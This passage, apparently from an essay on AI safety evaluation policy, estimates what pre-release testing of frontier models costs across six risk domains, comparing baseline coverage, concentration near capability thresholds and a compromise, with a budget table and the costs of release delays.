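Release delays could cost more than all the testing. If a new model would earn $1 million a day, a four-week wait costs $28 million. But teams in different domains can work at the same time, so testing a domain far from its threshold delays the release only if that test takes longest or shares staff with another. A light test that triggers expert testing late is more disruptive, because the experts can't start until the light test has finished. The developer can reduce this problem by running its light tests on an earlier version of the model, as long as it repeats them if later training changes the model much.

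Concentrating tests near capability thresholds also has hidden drawbacks, mainly when a developer discovers a danger late. METR estimates that recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks took teams of software engineers months to develop. A developer that learns just before release that its model has crossed a threshold in a neglected domain must hold the model back, release it with hurried safeguards or accept the risk. The engineering costs about the same whether it starts early or late, but starting late means a finished model can't be released until the filters are ready. Hurried filters are also more likely to block legitimate scientific questions, because the developer has had less time to refine them with users.

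### An illustrative budget for six domains

Suppose a developer makes four releases a year and lists six domains, two near a threshold (cyber offence and biology) and four far from one. The budget below uses these figures:

- **Running a light test:** $5,000, an estimate based on the hacking and earth-science prices.
- **Checking its result:** $10,000, an assumption of five expert-days.
- **Building light tests:** $400,000 per domain per year, using METR's estimate for the virology test and assuming that each test lasts a year.
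- **A deep test:** $160,000, an estimate based on the Code's 20 business days and the assumed team size and pay.
- **A human uplift trial in biology:** $1.9 million, the reported cost of the 2025 trial, once a year under every policy.

Baseline coverage here means running a light test and a deep test in each of the six domains at every release. Concentration means running both tests only in the two domains near capability thresholds. The compromise adds light tests in the other four and allows for one triggered deep test a year. All the totals are estimates.

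| Yearly cost | Baseline coverage | Concentration | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building light tests | $2.40 million | $0.80 million | $2.40 million |
| Running and checking light tests | $0.36 million | $0.12 million | $0.36 million |
| Planned deep tests | $3.84 million | $1.28 million | $1.28 million |
| Triggered deep test | None | None | $0.16 million |
| Uplift trial in biology | $1.90 million | $1.90 million | $1.90 million |
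| **Total** | **$8.50 million** | **$4.10 million** | **$6.10 million** |
| Expert-days, excluding the trial | 2,040 | 680 | 840 |

The compromise costs $2 million a year more than concentration. Of that, $1.6 million goes on building tests for the four domains far from capability thresholds, and only $80,000 on running them. The extra $2 million could instead pay for a second uplift trial, if the developer found people to run it. This is probably the best argument for concentration in this budget.

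The biology team needs 340 expert-days a year under all three policies, excluding the trial. Baseline coverage needs three times as many expert-days overall as concentration, but most of the extra work falls to specialists in other fields.

The totals depend heavily on the price and lifespan of the light tests. If the developer could use good public tests in the four far domains, the compromise would cost only $0.4 million more than concentration. If each of those tests cost as much as LAB-Bench and lasted a year, the difference would be $12 million.

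The cost of baseline coverage depends mainly on how much expert work the developer requires. If the developer cut each deep test from 20 days to five, the yearly total would fall to $5.62 million, less than the cost of the compromise. But cyber offence and biology would then also get only a week of expert testing per release.

These totals exclude release delays and harm to the public. If a late discovery delayed a model by three months, and the model would have earned $1 million a day, the developer would lose about $90 million. The compromise's extra $2 million would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a delay by a little over two percentage points. It could do that only if the light tests gave engineers enough warning to build the safeguards in time.
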